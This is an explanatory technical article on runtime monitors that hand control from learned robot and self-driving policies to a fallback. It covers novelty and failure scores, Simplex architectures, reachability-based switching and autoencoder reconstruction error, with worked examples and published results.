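# When robots and self-driving cars hand over control because a learned score says they are out of their depth

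## What does it mean to hand over control when a score crosses a threshold?

In many robots and some vehicles, a neural network called the policy turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers usually train a robot policy on recordings of people doing the task, and it can fail without warning in situations the recordings did not cover. One remedy is to run a second component, the monitor, which reduces the current situation to a number called the score. A rule called the gate takes control away from the policy when the score exceeds a threshold. Whatever receives control is called the fallback.

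The idea of handing control to a backup is older than learned policies. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a general design with a primary controller that nobody can fully verify, a monitor, and a backup that replaces or corrects unsafe commands. In its opening example, the primary controller is a human pilot, a student who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

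That monitor could use the physics of flight. No comparable equation measures how different a kitchen looks from the kitchens in the training data, so the monitors in this field compute their score with a trained network.

### One turn of the loop

A robot arm might run a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The policy encodes each observation from the cameras and joint sensors as a long list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a short sequence of movements. SmolVLA, the small model studied in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026), outputs 50 movements at a time. The monitor computes its score from the observation, the features or the planned movements. If the score is below the threshold, the arm carries out some or all of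 the movements and the loop starts again. If it is above, the fallback takes over.

A single high score may come from a brief disturbance, such as a hand passing in front of the camera. Some monitors therefore add up the scores from the last few steps and compare the total with the threshold. When Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) judged each step on its own in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, the monitor flagged most of the successful runs as failures.

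Control can also go back to the policy, either when a person releases it or when the score has stayed low for a while. It makes sense to set a stricter condition for the return than for the handover, because if both used the same threshold, a score hovering around it would switch control back and forth.

### Who takes over, and how much time that needs

Another controller on board can take over within a fraction of a second. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture when the second controller is simple enough to verify. The handover has to happen while that controller can still prevent a failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away, which has not hit anything yet but which no backup can save. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents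 a monitor for a walking robot designed around this requirement. The monitor estimates whether a given fallback policy could still prevent a fall, and it treats situations where that estimate is very uncertain as unrecoverable.

The time needed to stop safely depends on the machine and how it is moving. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop, and it may end up in a live traffic lane. A robot arm can stop almost at once, but a walking robot can't if it is in mid-stride.

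People are the slowest to take over. Someone already watching a robot arm, hand on the controls, may need about a second. A driver who has been reading needs several seconds to look up, make sense of the traffic and steer, and a remote operator first has to build a picture of the scene from camera feeds. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) covers monitors that halt the policy so that a user can intervene. Halting removes the time pressure wherever standing still is safe.

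On the road, the fallback depends on the level of driving automation. The standards body SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and three of them matter here.

| Level | Who drives | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises | The driver, at every moment |
| 3 | The system, under set conditions; the driver may look away | The driver, after a takeover request |
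| 4 | The system, under set conditions | The system itself |

The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the manufacturer designed the system. A level 4 vehicle that cannot continue its trip must reach a minimal risk condition (a stable, stopped state, such as parked on the hard shoulder) without relying on anyone inside. Some handovers on the road involve no learned score, because a rain sensor or a map can show that the car is about to leave its domain.

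### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

Monitors compute two kinds of score. A novelty score rises as the input looks less like the training data, while a failure score estimates how likely the policy is to fail or to depart from what an expert would do. Using a novelty score to predict failure causes both false alarms and missed failures, because a policy can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones.

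*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports an experiment in which a novelty score produced both false alarms and misses. Two simulated mobile robots had to close a box. They succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in training, and in 41% when Agia's team changed the boxes' size and proportions. One of the monitors measured only novelty, by comparing the policy's features for the current scene with its features from 50 successful runs. With the unfamiliar boxes, it raised an alarm in every run, including those in which the robots closed the box. The alarms in those successful runs were false. With the familiar boxes, it caught only a quarter of the failures and missed the rest, because nothing about the scene was unusual.

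A failure score did much better on the same unfamiliar boxes. It measured how much the planned movements changed from one step to the next, and it flagged 99% of the failures while wrongly flagging 7% of the successes. But it was designed to detect erratic behaviour, and it caught 44% of the failures in other tests, where the robots mostly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing.

Novelty still has some value as a warning. Keller and colleagues altered a simulated robot's inputs by dimming the lights, moving the camera or rewording the instruction, then compared how well their novelty scores detected each change with how much it lowered the robot's success rate. Changes that were easier to detect tended to lower success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match). But there were large exceptions. Among the changes that one score detected almost perfectly, some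 lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made the robot fail completely, while changes to the scene that were harder to detect lowered it by about 40 points.

Novelty scores are attractive in practice because they require no examples of failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues point out that collecting such examples can endanger the robot and its surroundings.

### One network or several

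The standard way to detect when a network is out of its depth is to train several copies, called an ensemble, and compare their outputs. The copies agree where the training data determine the answer and tend to disagree elsewhere, so the size of their disagreement is used as the score. A single-model score is instead computed from only the one network that is already running.

Extra computation matters on a robot because its computer is small and it has little time to act. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) timed ensembles on recorded runs of a real arm in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. A four-member ensemble added 251 milliseconds to each computation of the next movements, making it 2.48 times as long. A two-member ensemble added 89 milliseconds. A 251-millisecond delay may be tolerable for the arm, but a car moving at 30 metres per second covers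 about seven and a half metres in that time. Each extra member is also another full network to train and hold in memory.

Keller and colleagues use a single-model score that compares the policy's features for a new observation with stored features from the training demonstrations. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 38.8 minutes for a two-policy ensemble. The single-model score tracked the policy's success across tasks about as well as the ensemble did, with a rank correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.75.

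That parity may be misleading, because simply counting each task's demonstrations in the training data reached 0.82. This suggests the test mainly measured how well a score identified which tasks the data covered. A gate's job is closer to ranking situations within one task, and every score had difficulty doing that on the benchmark's standard starting positions.

Other evidence favors ensembles. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested alarms during execution, in simulation and on a real arm. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Their two-member ensemble reached 72%, against 64% for the best competitor, a single-model novelty score. Most of the gap came from false alarms. The ensemble raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two novelty scores. The single-model score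 is faster and uses less memory, but whether it matches an ensemble's accuracy depends on the test.

### A score worked by hand

The Mahalanobis distance is among the oldest single-model scores and easy to compute on paper. It measures how far a new input's features lie from the average of the training features, in units of how much the training features normally vary in that direction:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

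Here x is the new feature vector, μ is the mean of the training features, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Suppose a network has only two features, uncorrelated, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 1. The formula becomes D = √(x₁²/4 + x₂²/1). An input at (4, 0) scores √(16/4) = 2, and an input at (0, 4) scores √(16/1) = 4. Both are four units from the mean in straight-line distance, but in training the first feature is that far from its mean much more often than the second. With a threshold of 3, the gate stops only the second input.

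The threshold of 3 in this example is arbitrary. In practice designers set it from data, for instance with conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successful runs. Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and classifiers have one mean for each class. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the usual score for that case, which is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, computed with one covariance matrix for all classes. The example would then have scores of 4 and 16 and a threshold of 9, and the result would be the same.

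### Measuring how good a score is

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Researchers use summary measures to compare scores without first fixing a threshold. In the definitions below, a positive is a case that should set off the alarm.

- **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
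- **Average precision** starts from precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and averages it as the threshold comes down and the monitor catches more and more of the positives.
- **The false-positive rate at 95% detection** is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm once the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the positives. Lower is better. Some papers on image recognition treat familiar inputs as the positives, and the figure is then the share of new inputs that slip through when the monitor accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

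Average precision is the strictest of these measures when positives are rare, as they are on the road. Suppose one camera frame in 1,000 shows something that should stop the car, and a monitor catches 95% of those frames with a false-positive rate of 5%. In 100,000 frames it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is correct, even though the monitor's AUROC could be excellent.

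### Feature collapse

The same score can work much better on one network than on another. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports false-positive rates of 58.2% and 31.3% for the Mahalanobis score on two similar image models, and attributes much of the problem to feature vectors whose lengths vary in ways the formula does not account for. Rescaling all vectors to the same length reduces this problem.

A more fundamental problem is feature collapse, in which a network maps a new input onto the features of familiar ones, losing the information that sets it apart before the monitor computes a score. In the worked example, the network would place the strange input at, say, (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 4). The score would drop from 4 to 0.5, and any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag nearly every other input.

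Ordinary training can remove the information a network needs to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in image classifiers trained on a single kind of picture, such as satellite images or tissue slides. Features shared by all the training pictures don't help tell the classes apart, so training does nothing to preserve them, but those same features would show that a picture came from elsewhere. The Mahalanobis formula cannot restore the lost signal by dividing by the variance. In practice, a small constant must be added to the variances to keep them away from zero, and this limits how much the formula can amplify faint differences. In the paper's tests, the false-positive rate at 95% detection could exceed 50% even for extreme changes of subject. A policy trained in one laboratory may well have a similar problem,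 but the paper did not test policies.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, tried a cure. They required that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs, so that the network could not squash different inputs together. The test was to tell photographs of animals and vehicles, which the network had trained on, from pictures of house numbers. Without the constraint, one method had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than a coin toss; with it, 0.959. The two versions used different network designs, so the constraint may not deserve all the credit, and a second method improved less, from 0.876 to 0.958. The coin-toss version still classified its own photographs with 93.6% accuracy. Good performance on familiar inputs is therefore no sign that a distance score will work.

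The fix has to be made during training, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add a monitor to a finished policy. Keller and colleagues left the policy as it was and accepted the risk. In one test, they shifted the robot's reported hand position by 3 centimetres. The faster of their two whole-policy scores, which uses averaged and compressed features from deep in the network, had an AUROC of 0.50. A separate score that used the position values before the network combined them with the images had an AUROC of 1.00.

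## When can a simpler controller be trusted to take over?

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module monitors the machine and chooses between an unverified policy and a simple, verified fallback. The architecture comes with a proof that the machine stays safe however badly the policy behaves. Lui Sha set out the idea in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

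*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares the arrangement to a driving-school car in which the instructor has a second wheel and brakes. The student may drive for as long as the instructor could still prevent a crash. The paper also notes that a safe decision module is trivial to build, because it can choose the fallback every time. It is harder to build one that leaves the policy in control as much as possible and still switches to the fallback in time.

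### The last safe moment

R is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. R contains no unsafe states, and whenever the fallback acts from a state in R, the next state is also in R. Before each action, the decision module predicts where the policy's proposed action would lead. The action goes through if the predicted state is in R; otherwise, the fallback acts. A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves it, whatever the policy proposes.

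Take a car heading straight for a stationary obstacle, with full braking as the fallback. R consists of the states in which the obstacle is farther away than

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car covers 7.5 metres during the delay and 22.5 metres while braking, so it needs 30 metres. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car travels another 1.5 metres between checks, and the switch has to come at 31.5 metres or earlier.

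If the switch comes at 25 metres, the car will still be moving at about 7 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 52.5 metres to stop, and a decision module set for a dry road will switch much too late. The proof covers only a car whose delay, braking and distance match the numbers in the formula.

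### Finding the limits of a fallback

Few machines have a safe region that a simple formula describes exactly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) approximates the safe region of a pendulum that a motorised arm has to keep balanced upright. It uses the formula xᵀPx < 1, where x lists how far the angles and speeds are from perfect balance and P is a matrix that the team found by optimisation. The value of xᵀPx is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. The fallback takes over at 1 and gives control back at 0.1. Like a learned monitor, this gate compares a score with a threshold, but its score comes from the equations of motion. The team simulated the fallback from many points along the edge while varying the pendulum's physical constants by 5%, and found no point from which the fallback failed.

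Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used simulation to find the safe region. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The fallback was a standard steering method that aims for a point 1 metre ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second. They ran it from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, about 1.19 million simulations, and recorded where it settled back onto the path. In the region they accepted as safe, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres. They tightened that limit by 5 centimetres, the distance the robot can cover between two decisions. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so the fallback keeps control for at least that long after every switch.

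They then tested two policies on a simulated track with square corners, one fully trained and one whose training they had cut short to make it unsafe.

| Controller | Largest deviation from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Half-trained policy with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained policy with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
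| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Simplex kept both policies within the 1-metre limit, which neither managed alone. But the 0.936-metre deviation was well above 0.681 metres, the worst case in the simulations, because the track had sharper corners than the random paths. The limit left enough margin for the difference this time. On this track, the fully trained policy with Simplex was no faster than the fallback alone and strayed further. On a gently curving track, where the policy rarely if ever lost control, the combination was about 9% faster than the fallback.

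A larger safe region would leave the policy in control for longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) therefore uses several verified fallbacks and computes the safe region for the current context while the robot is driving. The system stayed safe under injected faults, and it protected a robot whose policy had learned by copying demonstrations.

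### A fallback in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, applies the same principle in operational aircraft. The aircraft had carried it since autumn 2014. In the 2016 incident, the system intervened late. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the pilot's instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered a recovery at 12,500 feet and again at 11,000. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, at 9,000 feet.

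Fighter pilots dive steeply on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interrupted every dive. Hobbs and colleagues therefore list avoiding nuisance interventions among the properties such systems need. Auto GCAS can wait to intervene because it can calculate how much height a pull-up needs.

### Checking the plan instead of the controller

The classic design requires engineers to verify the fallback controller in advance, which is hard for machines with complicated motion. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) drop that requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* and instead check each of the fallback's plans just before using it.

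At every step, the policy proposes a command, and the fallback controller adds commands to form a plan that ends with the machine in a state it can safely hold indefinitely, such as parked at the roadside. The decision module simulates the plan. If the whole plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command, which is the policy's. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier. That plan has already passed the check, so the machine always has a safe way to continue.

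The proof requires a safe plan at the start, a correct decision module and an accurate model of the machine, including limits on outside disturbances. The fallback controller can even be a neural network, because the proof does not depend on how it works. The proof does not cover switching to a stronger learned policy and trusting its actions unchecked.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that all flew toward the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the run-time checks and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. When the checks were used with 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, still above the required separation. In a four-aircraft case, the networks were safe on their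 own, but they sent the aircraft on wide detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart. With the checks, the aircraft flew much straighter and still kept 1,600 feet apart.

Run-time checks can allow for uncertainty by computing every state the machine might reach instead of a single predicted path. Musau and colleagues did this on a one-tenth-scale racing car, which switched to the fallback controller if any reachable position overlapped an obstacle. They assumed that moving opponents would keep their speed and direction for a short time, so the guarantee no longer applies if an opponent swerves.

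### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control after it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the policy take back control. One of its rules simulates the policy for a set number of steps and returns control only if the policy would not trigger another switch in that time. Another returns control only once the machine is a set distance inside the safe region. Both rules are stricter than the one for switching to the fallback.

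The policy is also retrained while the fallback controls the machine. It keeps proposing actions, which the machine does not carry out, and a simulator predicts where each would have led. The penalty is large for actions that would have taken the machine out of the safe region.

The penalty mattered a great deal when Phan and colleagues trained policies to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, the fallback's action replaced each unsafe proposal, and the policy learned from the replacement. In the other, the policy learned from its own proposal and the penalty attached to it. In tests from 1,000 starting states, the policies trained on replacements proposed an unsafe action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. A likely reason is that training on replacements gave the policy no feedback on its own mistakes.

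### When the state estimate is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the decision module receives the machine's true state. Phan and colleagues state this assumption and add that reconstructing the full state from partial observations is prone to error. If a neural network estimates the state from camera images, the assumption may fail precisely when the scene is unfamiliar.

Suppose the car that needs 30 metres to stop is 25 metres from an obstacle, but the network estimates the distance at 60 metres. The decision module compares 60 with 30 and leaves the policy in control, so the car crashes even though the module's logic is correct. A more sophisticated fallback would not help if it relied on the same estimate.

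A novelty score, such as a distance in feature space or an autoencoder's reconstruction error, might show that the image is unusual and that the estimate may therefore be wrong. But it cannot replace the test for the safe region, because it does not measure how much room is left to stop. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the run-time safety layer for machines that use large pretrained models. They would use test data to set some of the thresholds, but caution that thresholds set this way are not formal guarantees.

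Researchers have studied the problem on TaxiNet, an experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Checking the network's estimates against such a limit is not enough because, as *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, the aircraft can reach an error state even if every estimate lies in the safe range.

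*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) adds a monitor that checks the values of neurons in three late layers of the network for patterns associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. After a set number of failed checks in a row, the aircraft stops and abandons the run. The analysis gives probabilities, such as the chance that a run is abandoned, but does not prove that the aircraft will never stray.

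Another remedy is to keep learned perception out of the safety system. Nesti and colleagues did this with a small rover that drove along a corridor. The decision module and the fallback used only a laser scanner, which measures distances directly. As the rover approached an obstacle, the system limited its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and finally stopped it until a person gave permission to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. But the corridor was only about two metres wide, so the team had to make the safety zones smaller at the sides than in front to avoid many false alarms. They left novelty detection for future work.

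*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception, so that a learned perception system and a safety-oriented one can cooperate. It favours using different algorithms or sensors over duplicating one, since copies can share faults.

### Keeping a way out open

Distance sensors cannot detect every danger. A drone may have the exact position of its landing pad and be able to reach it, but it should not land if the pad is covered in burning debris. A monitor has to detect that the scene is abnormal, and the drone must still have somewhere else to go when the alarm comes.

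*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that allows only actions that leave a recovery possible. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a planner computes the next few seconds of movement, carries out the first action and then plans again. At every step, it also computes a recovery plan. If the monitor raises an alarm, the machine follows the recovery plan from the step before. For an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator, the fallback was to brake.

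If a recovery plan exists at the start and the monitor has not already raised an alarm, the machine will provably stay within its limits from then on, including after an alarm. But the machine starts the recovery plan only when the monitor raises an alarm, so it won't use the plan if the monitor misses a failure.

The planner also has to choose a recovery, which may take time. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) built AESOP, which combines a fast novelty score with a slow language model. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and a small language model turns the list into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The novelty score is high when the embedding resembles none of those stored from normal operation. In their tests, they set the threshold so that 95% of normal observations scored below it.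 Detection and embedding together took about 53 milliseconds on a computer suitable for a drone.

When an alarm goes off, a large language model receives a description of the scene and decides whether to carry on or switch to one of the recovery options. Meanwhile, the planner computes a separate plan for each recovery option, but requires all of them to begin with the same movements for as long as the language model might need to answer. In practice, the drone slows down. If the answer arrives in time, the drone can still reach whichever recovery area the model picks.

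In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP reached the chosen recovery area every time. The 2023 planner, which makes no allowance for the language model's delay, did so in 23%, and a planner that looked for a recovery only after the danger was detected did so in 15%. These figures show the value of preparing a recovery in advance, but they do not measure how well the language model chose. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual flight situations, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, ordered a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. In the other 11% of dangerous cases, the drone would have continued as normal.

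The guarantee also holds only if the answer arrives within a fixed time limit. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds. In the hardware tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average over the network and GPT-4 took 18.9, long enough for a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second to cover 47 metres. Faster models shorten the wait but don't guarantee a maximum, and a drone that loses its connection may get no answer at all. Sinha and colleagues leave open how the system should choose a fallback when time runs out.

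The slow second check makes false alarms less disruptive. In one real drone flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the novelty alarm, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. The system still has to avoid constant alarms, though. In simulated driving, a version that computed embeddings directly from camera images flagged 5% of normal observations. When Sinha and colleagues removed the routes with anomalies from its stored examples, so that it was tested on unfamiliar roads, the figure rose to 57%. A vehicle with that monitor would repeatedly slow down on ordinary streets to query the language model.

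## Can reconstruction error tell a robot that it is somewhere new?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. It can be trained on unlabeled images. If those images show only a robot's normal surroundings, the list can hold little beyond what they have in common. An image of somewhere new should therefore come out blurred or distorted, and the size of the difference between the original and the rebuilt image can serve as a novelty score.

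### From pixels to a threshold

The usual error is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones:

e(x) = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here x is the original image, x′ is the rebuilt one, and N is the number of pixel values (width times height times three colours). The designer computes this error for each training image and picks a threshold that few of the errors exceed, such as their 95th or 99th percentile.

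Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, fit a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to the training errors and use it to set the threshold. In their example, the curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. If the designer accepts false alarms on 1% of normal images, the threshold is about 0.065. Accepting 5% lowers it to about 0.056.

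Both methods control only the false-alarm rate, and only on images like those in training. The miss rate depends on how badly the autoencoder reconstructs whatever the robot meets later, which cannot be determined from the training errors.

Averaging the error over the whole image also hides small objects. Suppose the autoencoder cannot rebuild an object that covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 200 by 66 image, or 0.8% of its area. Even if the squared error there is 0.5, the average rises only from 0.038 to about 0.042, well below either threshold. This is one reason detectors for unknown obstacles on the road score each pixel separately.

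### A robot that drives faster in familiar places

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to decide when a robot could trust a learned collision predictor. A robot that relies on measured distances has to drive slowly enough to stop within the space it has measured. Their collision predictor was a network that worked directly from camera images, which show what is beyond that space, so the robot could speed up when the view ahead looked like places where it had driven safely before.

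The robot used the network's predictions unless the autoencoder's error on an image was above the 99th percentile of the training errors. In that case, it switched to a cautious behaviour that did not depend on the network. In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline. In unfamiliar ones, it drove cautiously and collected images for further training. A robot could also start with no training, treating every image as new and speeding up in each kind of place as it became familiar.

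The 50% gain in speed comes from the collision predictor. It was measured in familiar places, so it does not test the autoencoder, which matters in unfamiliar ones. If the autoencoder fails to flag an unfamiliar place, the extra speed could be dangerous. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot going 50% faster needs 2.25 times the distance to stop.

Hallways are also an easy place to test the method because they look much alike. Chen, Yoon and Shao report in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2020) that Richter and Roy themselves considered their environment highly structured and unlike real driving.

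### Daylight, darkness and a broken camera

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues applied the idea to driving on real roads in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection* (2018). They recorded about four hours of driving around Boston and trained a single network both to steer and to rebuild the image. It compresses 39,600 pixel values into 25 numbers, one of which is the steering command. The network steered less accurately than one trained only to steer. Its steering loss on test images was 14% higher, which the team equates to 1.4 degrees at the steering wheel.

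A variational autoencoder gives a range for each of its numbers instead of a single value. The monitor draws 20 samples from those ranges and rebuilds the image from each, which yields an average and a spread for every pixel. The score is

D = average over all pixels of |original − average rebuilt value| / spread

Like the Mahalanobis distance, the formula scales each deviation by the normal variation at that point in the image. An error of 0.2 counts as 2 where the spread is 0.1, and as 10 where the spread is 0.02. Distant scenery and the outlines of other cars, which 25 numbers can't capture in detail, therefore no longer dominate the score.

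After training on daytime images, the network flagged 97% of night-time frames and every frame from a malfunctioning camera. Night was an easy test, since a check of average brightness might have caught most of those frames too. The experiment also did not measure whether the network could still steer in the dark.

Amini and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so one training frame in twenty exceeds it. Their camera recorded about 30 frames a second, which means 1.5 false alarms a second on average. A gate would have to combine many frames before taking control away from the policy.

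### Unfamiliar images that are easy to rebuild

An autoencoder that can rebuild complicated scenes can often rebuild simple ones too, even if they are unlike anything it trained on. Chen and colleagues trained one on real roads in Mountain View, California, and tested it on images from a model car driving indoors. The indoor scenes were so plain that the autoencoder rebuilt them with less error than its own training images. A gate that hands over control when the error is large would therefore have left the policy in control.

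One remedy is to check the image's code, the compressed numbers from which the autoencoder rebuilds it, as well as the reconstruction error. The autoencoder may rebuild a strange picture accurately even when its code is unusual. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) combines the reconstruction error with the distance between a new image's code and the codes of the training images, and finds that this improves detection with little extra computation. The distance doesn't help if feature collapse gives the strange picture an ordinary code.

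Another remedy is to stop reconstructing the image. In *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, Wellhausen and colleagues (2020) wanted a legged robot to recognise terrain it could safely cross. An ordinary classifier needs examples of both safe and unsafe ground, and it tends to be overconfident about ground unlike its training examples. The researchers instead defined normal ground by the robot's own experience and treated unusual ground as possibly unsafe.

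They compared several anomaly detectors and several kinds of image. The best combination used a feature extractor followed by a normalizing flow, a network that converts features into a simple bell-shaped distribution, from which it can calculate how probable the input is. Its input combined colour, depth and the direction each patch of ground faces, and its AUROC was over 0.95. Depth and slope are directly relevant to whether a robot can walk somewhere, and they depend less on lighting than colour does.

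### Light and weather

Changes in lighting can make reconstruction error misleadingly high or low. Chen and colleagues gradually brightened road images, as strong sunshine would. The steering network's error grew, but the reconstruction errors of an ordinary and a variational autoencoder did not reflect the change, even at levels a person would notice at once. The researchers suggest that squared pixel error is not very sensitive to brightness.

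Stocco and Calzana had trouble with false alarms instead. They tested their monitor, SelfOracle, on three driving networks and three tracks in a simulator made by the online school Udacity. Each network drove each track once in sunny conditions like those it was trained in, and seven times with changing daylight, rain, snow or fog. The monitor then processed the recorded images. An alarm counted as correct if it came in a three-second stretch that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

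With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder caught 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. In sunny weather it raised false alarms in 4.6% of the harmless stretches, close to the 5% target. In altered weather the false-alarm rate was 11.9%, and only 28% of the alarms came before a failure, while the rest came in conditions that the driving network handled. A threshold set for 1% reduced the false-alarm rate in altered weather to 5.2%, but caught only 56% of the failures. The paper's introduction reports the 77% together with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal driving, a combination that its detailed results do not support.

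SelfOracle warned of crashes up to six seconds ahead. Surprisingly, its warnings were almost as accurate at long lead times as at short ones. Stocco and Calzana caution that this may be because the weather on the tracks changed gradually, so conditions were unusual nearly all the time. If so, the score was largely detecting bad weather, in which crashes are more common, and gave little information about when a crash would happen.

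The type of autoencoder made a large difference. A simple one with a single hidden layer caught 72% of the failures, nearly as many as the best. A convolutional one, with its threshold set by the same procedure, caught only 19 of the 526 (4%). It still ranked dangerous stretches above harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.864 compared with 0.924 for the best, so it missed failures mainly because of where the threshold was set.

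### Scores tied to the driving network

An autoencoder that receives only the camera image has no information about which parts of the image affect the steering. It also can't detect a badly trained driving network that makes mistakes on a familiar road in good weather.

Chen and colleagues use a map of the pixels that contribute most to the steering command, typically the edges of the lane. In their earlier 2019 paper, *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, an autoencoder rebuilds this map instead of the photograph. The 2020 design replaces reconstruction with a second network, which takes the map and ten numbers from near the end of the steering network and estimates how far the steering command is from the correct one. This estimate is a failure score in this report's terms.

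The estimate rose with the true steering error as the images became brighter. It also separated normal images from ones altered almost invisibly to mislead the steering network, while the autoencoders' scores for the two groups overlapped heavily. But the second network had trained on images altered by the same method, so it may do worse on other kinds of interference.

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) also turns attention maps into scores. Each map shows how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle, averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image. In normal driving the map is concentrated on the road, but before a failure it tends to spread into the background. The two best scores are the amount the map changes from one frame to the next and the error of an autoencoder that rebuilds the map.

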